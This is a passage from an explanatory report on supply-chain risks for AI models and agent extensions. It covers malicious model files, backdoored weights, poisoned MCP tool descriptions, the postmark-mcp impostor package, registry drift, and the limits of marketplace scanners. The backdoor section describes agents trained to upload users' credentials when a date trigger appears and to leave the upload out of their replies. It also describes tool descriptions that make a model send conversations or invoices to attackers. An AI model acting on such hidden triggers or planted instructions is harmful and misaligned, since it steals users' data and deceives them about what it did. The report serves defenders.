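| TensorFlow SavedModel and ONNX | Attackers can misuse some built-in operations | Yes |
| safetensors and GGUF | No, although the program that opens the file may have flaws | Yes |

Pickle files were still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so customers should check which file their software opens.

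PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now opens pickle files by default with a restricted loader that allows only functions on a short list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had a model this loader would reject. Some libraries turn the loader off so that their models work, which also removes the protection. PickleBall, the researchers' own loader, uses a separate list for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests, but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

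Malicious files are rare, but attackers do upload them. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a system called ModelShield that runs each model and records what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were on Hugging Face, about one in 2,600 of the models they scanned there, and none was a safetensors file. In 19 of them, the harmful behaviour appeared only when ModelShield used the model, so a test that just loaded the file would have missed it.

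Ali and Case identify two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was supposedly a version of the language model Qwen2 that needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was only 10 kilobytes, and that size alone could have made a customer suspicious. The malware gave the attacker a command line on the user's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it.

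By August 19 the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones. These counts are probably too low. In a sample of 10,000 models, the researchers used other scanners and manual inspection to confirm eight malicious models, and ModelShield had detected only five of them.

### Weights trained to misbehave

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain word, appeared in the prompt. Safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more specialised training has since reduced such backdoors in some models, even when the defenders did not know the trigger.

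These early models mostly produced harmful text. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) showed that an agent's weights can also hide a harmful action. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, a model whose weights anyone can download, on about 9,000 conversations, each in two copies. One copy had a date before 2026 and only the correct commands. The other had a date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The assistant's reply was the same in both copies and did not mention the upload.

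The resulting agents worked normally when the date was before 2026, so a customer who tested one in 2025 would have seen almost nothing wrong. When the date was in 2026, the agents also sent out the credentials in at least 99.6% of cases, and none of their replies in the main test mentioned it. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either. The larger poisoned agents scored about the same as the original model on average. The smaller ones scored about six percentage points lower, which a customer could easily have blamed on ordinary retraining.

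Pallakonda and colleagues also measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, but about 1,000 often did. Adding more clean data did not prevent it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often sent out credentials without the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

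Three of their methods detected the backdoor, and each requires different access:

- Anyone who runs an agent can check its commands before they take effect. A small model screens every command, and a larger one compares the most suspicious commands with the user's request. This caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, or about 17 in every 1,000. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test does not show how well the method would catch others.
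- Anyone who has the weights can make the agent's answers more random and run it many times. The backdoor then sometimes activates without its trigger.
- A model platform can train a clean model by the same process and compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Ordinary customers rarely know the process or have the resources to repeat it.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and tests whether each one changes the model in ways typical of a trigger, such as making its answer much more predictable. The scanner can succeed without finding the exact phrase because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the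 backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The scanner was less reliable when the harmful response varied, as when a model writes insecure code. It also needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on a model offered only as an online service.

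Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models but failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five poisoned models but labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, "suspicious". The scanner may help an investigator decide what to examine first, but a customer could not use it to approve a model.

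*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases related to a backdoor's trigger. For a model with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", the method found phrases about deployment, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would have a good clue but no proof.

None of these methods can show that a model is free of backdoors. Customers should use the scans to reject or investigate models, and should not give an agent access to important credentials just because a scan found nothing.

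### Backdoor or prompt injection?

Researchers usually classify tool poisoning as prompt injection, a term that describes how the attack works. Invariant Labs calls it a specialised form of indirect prompt injection, as do Huang and colleagues.

"Backdoor" describes what the attacker intended and gained, so written instructions can be a backdoor even if the code is harmless. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives the example of a tool description that does nothing until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you", then makes the model send the whole conversation to the attacker. This is a backdoor because the publisher added the instruction deliberately, hid it from the user, and can use it in every conversation.

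Prompt injection can also happen without a backdoor. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs used only the legitimate server and sent the user a message containing instructions for the model. The assistant read the message and revealed the user's contacts. Nobody had tampered with the extension, so removing it and investigating its publisher would have been the wrong response.

The label matters because companies often assign prompt injection and backdoors to different teams. If staff call a poisoned description "prompt injection", they may send it to the team that works on the model's behaviour, which might improve a filter but leave the malicious extension installed. If they call it a "backdoor", it may go to a software security team that examines the code, finds nothing wrong and closes the case.

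Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, avoid this by grouping threats according to how defenders fix them. Poisoned descriptions call for checks on the description itself. Hostile text in documents or messages calls for the host product to keep outside data separate from instructions. Impersonation and tampering call for signatures and proof of identity. A company could divide the work in a similar way:

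| Where the attack is | Who should lead the review | What to do if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description or skill instructions | Extension reviewers, with someone who knows how models respond to text | Remove the extension, replace exposed credentials and investigate the publisher |
| A message or document that an honest extension delivers | The team responsible for the host product | Limit what the model can do after reading outside text |
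| Code in a model file | Software security team | Delete the file and check every computer that opened it |
| Model weights | The team that tests models, with the security team | Stop using the model and check what its agents have done |

In June, Microsoft (2026) described an attack pattern that shows why someone has to be responsible for the text of tool descriptions. In its example, a finance team adds an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details, and the team's service owner approves it without a separate security review. Someone later changes the tool's description so that the agent sends a summary of 30 unpaid invoices with each check. The company's controls may not flag this because the tool is on the approved list, the analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the data goes to an approved server.

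Microsoft advises companies to review changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the agent's own system prompt. In the finance example, the service owner could still decide whether the team needs the tool, but a security reviewer would have to read the exact description before the agent could use it.

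## Extensions that change after approval

In Microsoft's finance example, the agent read a different tool description from the one the team had approved. Any part of an extension can change after approval. Reviewers approve a specific version, but if a settings file contains only a package's name or a remote server's address, users usually get whatever the publisher currently offers.

Publishers on the official Model Context Protocol registry can't edit a version's entry after publishing it, and they can't enter a range of versions in place of an exact one. But the label "latest" normally moves to each new version, so a user who asks for the latest version may get software that the reviewer never saw.

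### Updates, silent drift and hostile switches

Silent drift is a change in what an extension offers or where it connects while its name and identifiers stay the same. The reason is often harmless, such as a move to a new hosting company. In an ordinary update, by contrast, the publisher releases a new version under a new number, and customers can compare it with the old one.

In a "rug pull", a publisher deliberately turns a harmless extension into a malicious one. The change can come in a numbered update or unannounced, with no new version number. An outsider can also make the change, as in the Cursor incident, where the publisher had done nothing wrong.

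Shen and colleagues list several ways a publisher can change an extension after it has been approved. The publisher can replace a tool's description, move the server to another host, change the code behind the same tools, or add a malicious dependency. The publisher can also make many small changes, none of them alarming alone. To catch these, reviewers should compare each release with both the previous one and the version they originally approved.

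Users may never learn of a change. The NSA warns that a server they already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight MCP products, including development kits, host products and a scanner, to see what happens when an approved tool starts accepting more inputs. It could determine the behaviour of six, none of which asked for approval again. VS Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change.

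### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, Postmark confirmed that someone had impersonated it by publishing an npm package called postmark-mcp. The publisher first released 15 harmless versions, which helped to win users' trust. Version 1.0.16 contained a backdoor that sent blind copies of users' emails to an outside server.

The security company Koi, which discovered the backdoor, reports that the publisher copied Postmark's real code from GitHub and later added one malicious line, the only change in version 1.0.16. The assistant could still use the tool to send emails, so comparing tool descriptions would not have revealed the change, but comparing the package's code with the approved version would have.

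ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17. The fifteen clean versions before it therefore covered only about two days. Reviewers should look at how long an extension has existed rather than how many versions it has had.

The damage is uncertain. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. That guess assumes that a fifth of the downloads represented active organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails daily. The publisher deleted postmark-mcp from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they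 had sent by email.

Customers who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the backdoor but would still have been running an impostor's software. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so customers could have rejected the package from the start by checking Postmark's official documentation.

### The August 2026 registry census

*Same Name, Different Server* measured how often entries in the public MCP registry change. It collected all 21,643 servers and their 72,606 version records in August 2026, and scanned source code for 14,353 of them. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, it compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the previous version.

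Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% did so silently. The table lists the most common changes, as well as moves to a different host. One server can appear in several rows.

| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Added a package | 991 | 11.1% |
| Added a remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Removed a package | 840 | 9.4% |
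| Removed a remote address | 586 | 6.6% |
| Moved a remote address to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

The 40.6% figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. The census counted every rewritten description as silent drift, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had a rewritten description. These descriptions are catalogue entries of at most 100 characters, so some of the changes may only have corrected a typo.

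The 370 moves to a different host matter more, because a user who looks up the same name may now send data to a different company's computers, and the protocol gives no notice of the change. Most of the moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the host product can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Publishers may have been correcting new entries, but a review done at release can still be out of date within a day.

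Registry entries have no field for tool definitions (each tool's name, description and inputs), so a publisher could rewrite every instruction that the model reads without changing the entry. The census would have missed such changes, and its figures therefore probably understate how much servers change.

### Drift, popularity and false alarms

The census also found that servers with silent drift had weaker security. Their odds of a high-severity finding were 2.96 times those of other servers with several versions. Odds differ from probabilities. If 6% of the servers without silent drift had such a finding, an odds ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 16% of the drifting servers did.

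This does not show that drift causes weaknesses. The census's preferred explanation is that careless publishers may both change their entries often and write less secure code. The comparison also did not adjust for the amount of code, although larger projects had more findings. A customer can reasonably use silent drift to decide which servers to inspect first, but not to decide which are malicious.

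Popularity was a weak guide to a server's security. After adjusting for code size, age and other factors, the census found that the odds of a high-severity finding fell by about 22% each time the number of stars rose roughly 2.7-fold. These reductions compound over a large difference in stars, but popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the risk. Without the adjustment, stars and findings had almost no correlation. Stars, age, licence and the other visible signs together explained little about which servers had problems.

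The scanner searched for suspicious patterns, so some of its findings were false alarms. It flagged 9.57% of the scanned servers for network exposure without authentication, for example because they accepted connections from any computer. A reviewer checked 42 of these findings and judged 30 to be real, a precision of 0.71. The corrected share is therefore:

9.57% × 0.71 = 6.8%

With only 42 findings checked, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for problems the scanner missed.

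The scanner found no tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues had reported a few cases, but they used a different scanner and an earlier set of servers. The census searched source code for openly suspicious phrases, so it could have missed disguised instructions.

Only one person judged which alerts were false alarms, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. A third of the registry's servers had no source code that the census could scan, and these may differ from the rest.

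### The 89-day study

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026, and found it more stable. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of the servers did not change during the study, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

The census and Bharti counted changes differently and report different headline figures, but in both studies most entries stayed the same. In the census, 51.1% of servers with several versions changed over a period of up to eleven months. The servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry.

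Bharti also shows how easily a daily rate can mislead. About 1.47% of entries changed on a typical day. If a different set of servers changed each time, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers kept changing.

Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and selected the top 5%. This selection included only about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next, so re-checking only the selected servers would miss most of them. About half of all servers with new descriptions were not yet in the registry when Bharti made the ranking. Bharti recommends re-checking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the whole catalogue at regular intervals.

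Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner, and so has a financial interest in repeated checks. Others can test the recommendation because Bharti has released the data behind it, but they cannot test the scanner's own figures. In those figures, 747 of 18,543 stored verdicts (4%) applied to descriptions that publishers had since replaced. Customers who rely on a catalogue's safety rating should check which version the rating covers.

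### Pinning and hash checks

Pinning makes the installed software match the approved software. The customer records the exact version and the hash of each file, and the installer rejects anything else. A lockfile should do the same for every dependency, since pinning only the extension can still let its dependencies change.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pinned 16 MCP servers to exact versions and sent the same requests to 59 of their tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently. Three changed after a reinstall because their development kit accepted a range of versions of another library. Three others were weather tools that returned new content, and the seventh recommended documentation pages. None of the changes was evidence of malice, but they show that pinning a version does not guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way.

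Customers can pin tool definitions too. The host product or a gateway stores a hash of each approved definition and blocks the tool if the hash changes. It should also keep the full text, because a hash alone can't show what changed.

Changes to an extension's inputs deserve as much attention as changes to its description. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, began letting the agent choose which shell (the program that interprets commands) to use. Every old request still worked, so a compatibility check would have found nothing wrong. But a safety rule written for one shell might not stop a dangerous command in another.

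The disadvantage of asking for approval again after a change is the number of requests. Ameur and colleagues applied different rules for when to ask again to 604 releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026. Asking after any change to an existing tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests, and asking only about changed inputs would have produced 1,197. Their own rule, which requires approval when the new inputs might give the agent more power, would have produced 645.

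That rule ignores descriptions, so it would have missed the fact-of-the-day server that stole WhatsApp messages. Customers who want protection from tool poisoning also need to check descriptions, which adds work, but they can reduce it by reviewing each release as a whole. The 2,004 requests came from only 565 updates, and an administrator could review each update once for the whole company. If every user had to answer every request, many would probably start approving them without reading them.

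### Waiting periods and delayed fixes

A waiting period, also called a cooldown, delays the installation of a new release until it has been public for a set time. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had an attack window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them.

Many tools now include a waiting period for new releases, but the defaults vary. The JavaScript package manager pnpm waits 24 hours (mcollina, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*). Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, waits three days. VS Code waits two hours before it updates an editor extension automatically, and does not wait for new installations, manual updates or trusted publishers. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et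 al., 2026) found that 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days, but did not measure whether the delays prevented attacks.

Socket, a software security company, reports that critics say a patient attacker can wait too. The postmark-mcp case supports them. A seven-day wait would have ended on September 24, 2025, two days before the public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared. A customer who waited a week and then updated automatically could still have installed the backdoor. Waiting therefore does not replace comparing the update with the approved version.

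How much a delay to security fixes matters depends on how quickly the customer would otherwise install them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt releases with security fixes. The median was 110.6 days for projects with no sign of using Dependabot and 10.4 days for those that had set it up to propose every new version. Better-run projects may be more likely to use Dependabot, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a week's wait is short compared with the delay in projects that have no routine for updates, so pinning a version and forgetting to update it is the greater danger.

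A week can still be too long if attackers are already using a flaw, so Dependabot lets security updates skip the wait. This works only if someone has published an advisory, which is less likely for an MCP server than for a popular package. Customers should also confirm that the fix is real before they skip the wait, since an attacker could label a malicious release "urgent security fix". A reviewer can read the changed lines and approve the fix the same day.

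### When to review again

An approval should list the events that require a new review. The company can detect most of these automatically if it has kept the approved files and tool definitions.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The publisher releases a new version | Keep the old version during the waiting period, then compare the code, dependencies and tool definitions |
| Someone reports a serious flaw in the approved version | Review the fix immediately, or turn the extension off if there is no fix |
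| A tool's description or inputs change | Block the tool until a reviewer has read the new definition |
| A remote server moves to a different host | Stop sending data until the publisher confirms the move through a known contact |
| The extension gets a new owner or maintainer | Check the new person before accepting further releases |
| The extension asks for more access | Decide whether its purpose justifies the request |
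| The approval reaches its end date | Repeat the assessment, even if no change is visible |

New extensions need the closest monitoring. In a group of servers that Bharti tracked from their arrival, the rate of change fell by about two-thirds between the first week and the tenth.

### Why pinning does not fix a remote service

Pinning works only for files the customer holds. A customer can pin a remote service's address, its tool definitions and the program that connects to it, but the publisher can still replace the code that handles each request.

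According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI saves a copy of a ChatGPT app's tool definitions when the developer submits the app for review. Tool calls still go to the developer's live server, so the saved copy protects users from changed descriptions but not from changed code.

Accounts of how OpenAI handles new definitions conflict. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a new description had not appeared and was told that the developer had to submit a new version for review. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, ChatGPT picks up changes to a published server automatically, and eligible changes go live after automated checks. The two accounts may describe different stages of the product. Customers should ask which rule applies to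 them, because under the second, a new description could reach the model without a person reading it.

The most reliable way to keep the code from changing after approval is to run a reviewed copy of the server, and the NSA recommends running servers locally when possible. Many services, such as an online accounting system, don't offer this. Their customers can ask the publisher to announce changes in advance, though they would still depend on the publisher's honesty.

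Customers can also test a remote server from outside. Chen and colleagues developed ProbeID, which records a trusted server's responses to a set of requests and later checks whether the server still gives the same ones. When they replaced legitimate tools with altered ones in a trial, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks that received wrong data from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour.

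Such tests cannot detect a server that gives the right answer but secretly copies the data, as postmark-mcp did. Customers deciding which data to send to a remote service should assume that its code can change at any time.

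## How well review and scanning find malicious extensions

Few customers test a remote server or read a skill's code themselves. Most trust the marketplace to have checked an extension, or they use a scanner. Marketplace review and scanners both catch some malicious extensions, but they miss others and flag many harmless ones.

### What marketplaces check

A marketplace can check the publisher's identity, scan the extension automatically, have a person review it, and remove it after a complaint. Customers can learn little from a label such as "verified" unless they know which of these checks the marketplace made. The table summarises what Anthropic, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* and ClawHub describe.

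| Marketplace | Identity check | Automated scan | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic connectors | A paid Claude account, with no proof of domain ownership | Every submission | Only connectors that Anthropic selects for its Verified label |
| Anthropic plug-ins | A GitHub account that can change the plug-in's repository | Every version | By default, a reviewer publishes each version, and reads any that the scan holds back |
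| OpenAI plug-ins | A verified person or business, plus proof of control over the server's domain | Every package, and the tools on the connected server | A review team approves the plug-in |
| ClawHub skills | A GitHub account | Every release | An automated system gives the verdict, but serious cases can wait for review |

OpenAI's identity check is the strictest of these. The publisher has to place a code on the MCP server's domain, so an impostor could not easily list a server at another company's address. Anthropic requires developers to verify that they control the domains their software connects to, but it does not require technical proof for a listing in its directory.

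An identity check can also go out of date. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that some marketplaces send users to a GitHub repository instead of storing the skill themselves. If the owner changes their GitHub username, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and offer a different skill there. The researchers found seven vulnerable repositories, which supplied 121 skills. They told the marketplaces and reserved the names to protect users. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copies.

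Automated scans differ in what they look for. Anthropic rejects connector tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with other tools, or tell Claude to fetch its instructions from elsewhere. The fact-of-the-day server that stole WhatsApp messages would have broken these rules only after its tool description changed. OpenAI scans published MCP servers every day to catch this kind of change. If a tool's new description looks suspicious, OpenAI holds it back and keeps using the approved one. OpenAI also refuses public plug-ins that contain lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. This removes the risk from hooks without anyone having to work out which ones are malicious.

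Anthropic runs a security scan on each new version of a plug-in. If a version fails, later versions also have to wait until a reviewer clears the plug-in. Publishers whose versions pass may be able to release updates without a reviewer, depending on the setting Anthropic chooses for them.

Human review often checks quality more than security. Before Anthropic labels a connector Verified, reviewers test each of its tools, but Anthropic warns that this "isn't a security audit". An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* described these connectors as reviewed for "quality and security", so customers who remember the old wording may expect too much of the review. Anthropic picks connectors for this review because they seem highly useful, not because they seem risky, so an obscure connector with access to sensitive data may never get it.

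OpenAI's reviewers receive a test account, five examples of requests that the plug-in should handle, and three of requests that it should not. Reviewers can use these to check whether the plug-in works as described. However, the publisher writes the examples, so they are unlikely to reveal anything the publisher wants to hide.

Cursor publishes a checklist that developers can use before they submit a plug-in. It includes valid settings files, working file references and a clear scope, among other items. None of the items checks for malicious code, so a plug-in that meets the whole checklist could still contain a backdoor. The checklist does not describe how Cursor decides which plug-ins to list.

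Removal is the marketplace's last check. Anthropic can remove a listing in response to user complaints or security concerns. On ClawHub, any signed-in user can report a skill, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. ClawHub can then hide the skill, and may also hide the publisher's future releases until someone reviews the problem.

Complaints help only if someone notices the problem and the marketplace acts on it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, eight of which were still available on ClawHub when it was published that February. VS Code waits two hours before updating extensions automatically, which gives Microsoft and outside researchers little time to spot a bad release.

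### Four ways to examine an extension

A skill that copies meeting notes into a company's customer database needs to read an access key and send the notes over the internet. A skill that steals meeting notes would do much the same, so the scanner has to tell the two apart.

**Pattern matching** searches the files for text that often appears in dangerous code, such as a command that reads stored passwords. It is fast, gives the same result every time, and can point to the exact line. It would probably flag the meeting-notes skill, because it detects that the script reads a key and sends data but can't determine whether the script should. Similarly, about three in ten of the findings the registry census's reviewer checked were false alarms.

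Antivirus services such as Google's VirusTotal can also scan extensions. VirusTotal runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known malicious ones. This works well for malware that someone has already reported, but less well for a new script written for one skill, because no one has reported it yet.

**Reading by a language model** takes the skill's purpose into account. The model reads the instructions and scripts together and might detect that the notes go to an unrelated company. In their study of 31,132 skills, Liu and colleagues measured what this adds by comparing their scanner with two researchers' judgements of 200 skills. The researchers considered 63 of the 200 vulnerable.

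| Method | Share of vulnerable skills found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 91.2% | 71.4% |
| Patterns and language models | 82.5% | 86.7% |

The language models removed many false alarms, but they also filtered out some real problems. The final classifier missed 11 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged eight others, four of which were legitimate security tools. Its verdicts also varied. When Liu and colleagues ran it three times, it gave the same verdict in 94.5% of cases, and three differently worded prompts produced the same verdict in 91.0%.

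Checking **repository context** means looking at the project the skill comes from. If the meeting-notes skill is in the database company's own repository, alongside documentation that describes the connection, sending notes there makes sense. Holzbauer and colleagues did this with a language model for about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to do it regularly. But an attacker can write convincing documentation, and many skills have no surrounding project to examine.

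**Running the extension in a sandbox** and recording what it does gives the strongest evidence. The study that confirmed 157 malicious skills used this method. If the extension sends notes to an unexpected address, the tester sees it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as the most accurate but expensive to use on a whole registry.

A test run can miss a malicious skill if the skill's trigger doesn't occur during the test. Some attacks also leave little to record. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *MalSkillBench* that malicious code produced clear records of files, programs and connections, but instructions that merely changed the agent's answers did not. To detect those instructions, they had a language model judge the agent's replies.

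All four methods examine an extension at one moment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on code or instructions from an outside address, which the address's owner could change after the scan.

### Why the share of flagged skills varies so much

Studies of skills from late 2025 and the first half of 2026 reported figures from under 1% to more than 50%. The table shows what each study counted.

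| Study | Skills | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces, collected in December 2025 | Signs of malicious, careless or risky code | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub, up to February 2026 | Malicious skills confirmed by a person | 76 skills (1.9%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 from three marketplaces and GitHub, around March 2026 | Skills flagged by each marketplace's own scanners | ClawHub 46.8%, Skills.sh 23%, SkillsDirectory 6% |
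| Koc and colleagues | The latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills, May 2026 | Skills flagged by any of three scanners, or by all three | 52.8% by any, 0.69% by all three |

The 26.1% and 1.9% rates cannot be compared directly, because the first includes careless code as well as malicious code, while the second counts only skills that a person had confirmed as malicious. Liu and colleagues published the 26.1% figure in January 2026 and estimated that the true rate was between 23% and 30%.

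The 76 confirmed skills are also a minimum, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used their own scanner to choose which skills to check by hand and did not have time to check everything it flagged. The scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), of which about one in seven were confirmed. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells security scanners, and their report recommends Snyk's tool. This gives them a reason to emphasise the danger, although they also checked the confirmed cases by hand.

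The three marketplaces' rates reflect differences in their scanners more than differences in the safety of their skills. Holzbauer and other university researchers ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from two of the marketplaces. It flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh, a gap of less than three percentage points, while the marketplaces' own figures differ by almost 24 points. The researchers also used a language model, which flagged 38.8% on ClawHub and 27.3% on Skills.sh. The skills may therefore differ in safety too, but much less than the published rates suggest.

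The same scanner can flag very different shares of a marketplace's extensions at different times. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By May 31, Koc and colleagues found a rate of 8.0%. Neither team explains the drop. ClawHub had grown several times larger in between, and the two teams may have counted VirusTotal's results differently, so the lower rate alone does not show that ClawHub became safer.

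### How repository context changed the result

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most flags were false alarms, so they re-examined some of the 8,153 cases that both the Cisco scanner and their language model had rated as high risk. They excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to examine. They then drew a random sample of 3,000 from the rest and were able to download the repositories for 2,887.

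For each case, a language model read parts of the skill, the project's README and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms when they check a skill alone. It does not show that only 0.52% of the flagged skills were malicious, because the 15 cases counted were those where the skill fitted its project and the project looked suspicious. A malicious skill in an otherwise innocent project would not be counted. In 121 other cases, the skill was only weakly connected to its project or the project was immature, and some of those might deserve a closer look.

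The manual check was also small. Two researchers examined 18 repositories and considered all of them harmless. As many as 15% of all the repositories could still be malicious, because a sample that size could miss them.

### Three scanners on the same skills

ClawHub provides a better test of agreement because it runs several scanners on every skill. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a pattern-matching scanner, and SkillSpector, which uses patterns and a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive access. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they have an interest in presenting the scanners as complementary. They published the data so others can check the counts.

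SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.8% and the pattern matcher 6.6%. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on Skills.sh, where five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

Part of the reason is that the scanners look for different things. ClawHub's own review system, ClawScan, combines their results with information about the publisher to give a final verdict. It labeled 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these, mostly because of known malware in the files, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. Of the 25,504 skills ClawScan labeled suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

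A flag from SkillSpector often means that a skill has a lot of power, which may be reasonable. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer through an existing login. ClawScan rated the same skill clean because it disclosed what it did. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan checks whether a skill's abilities are disclosed and fit its purpose. ClawScan rated a remote control for Roku televisions as suspicious, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could also take commands through channels that its description did not make clear.

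Using a simple rule to combine the three scanners' results does not work well either. If ClawHub had blocked every skill that any of them flagged, it would have blocked more than half the registry and still missed 50 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious. If it had blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would have caught at most 14 of the 206.

ClawScan's verdicts are not proof, because nearly all of them came from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that had access to the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues therefore measured how often the scanners agreed, not how often they were right.

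Xiong and Zhang, from Monash University, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. They matched 276 skills exactly to archived files, and two experienced reviewers examined 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers judged that 69 of the 180 raised a concern that deserved human review. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills found | Share of flags that were right | Share of other skills left unflagged |
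|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 50.7% | 84.5% |
| Pattern matching | 21.7% | 74.8% | 95.4% |

Among ClawHub skills that no scanner had flagged, about 24% still deserved review. The reviewers counted privacy and financial concerns as well as malice, so this is not the share that are malicious. The 276 skills had also not changed since March, so they may not be typical. Still, the scanners together missed many things that a careful person would want to ask about.

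### Testing scanners on known malicious skills

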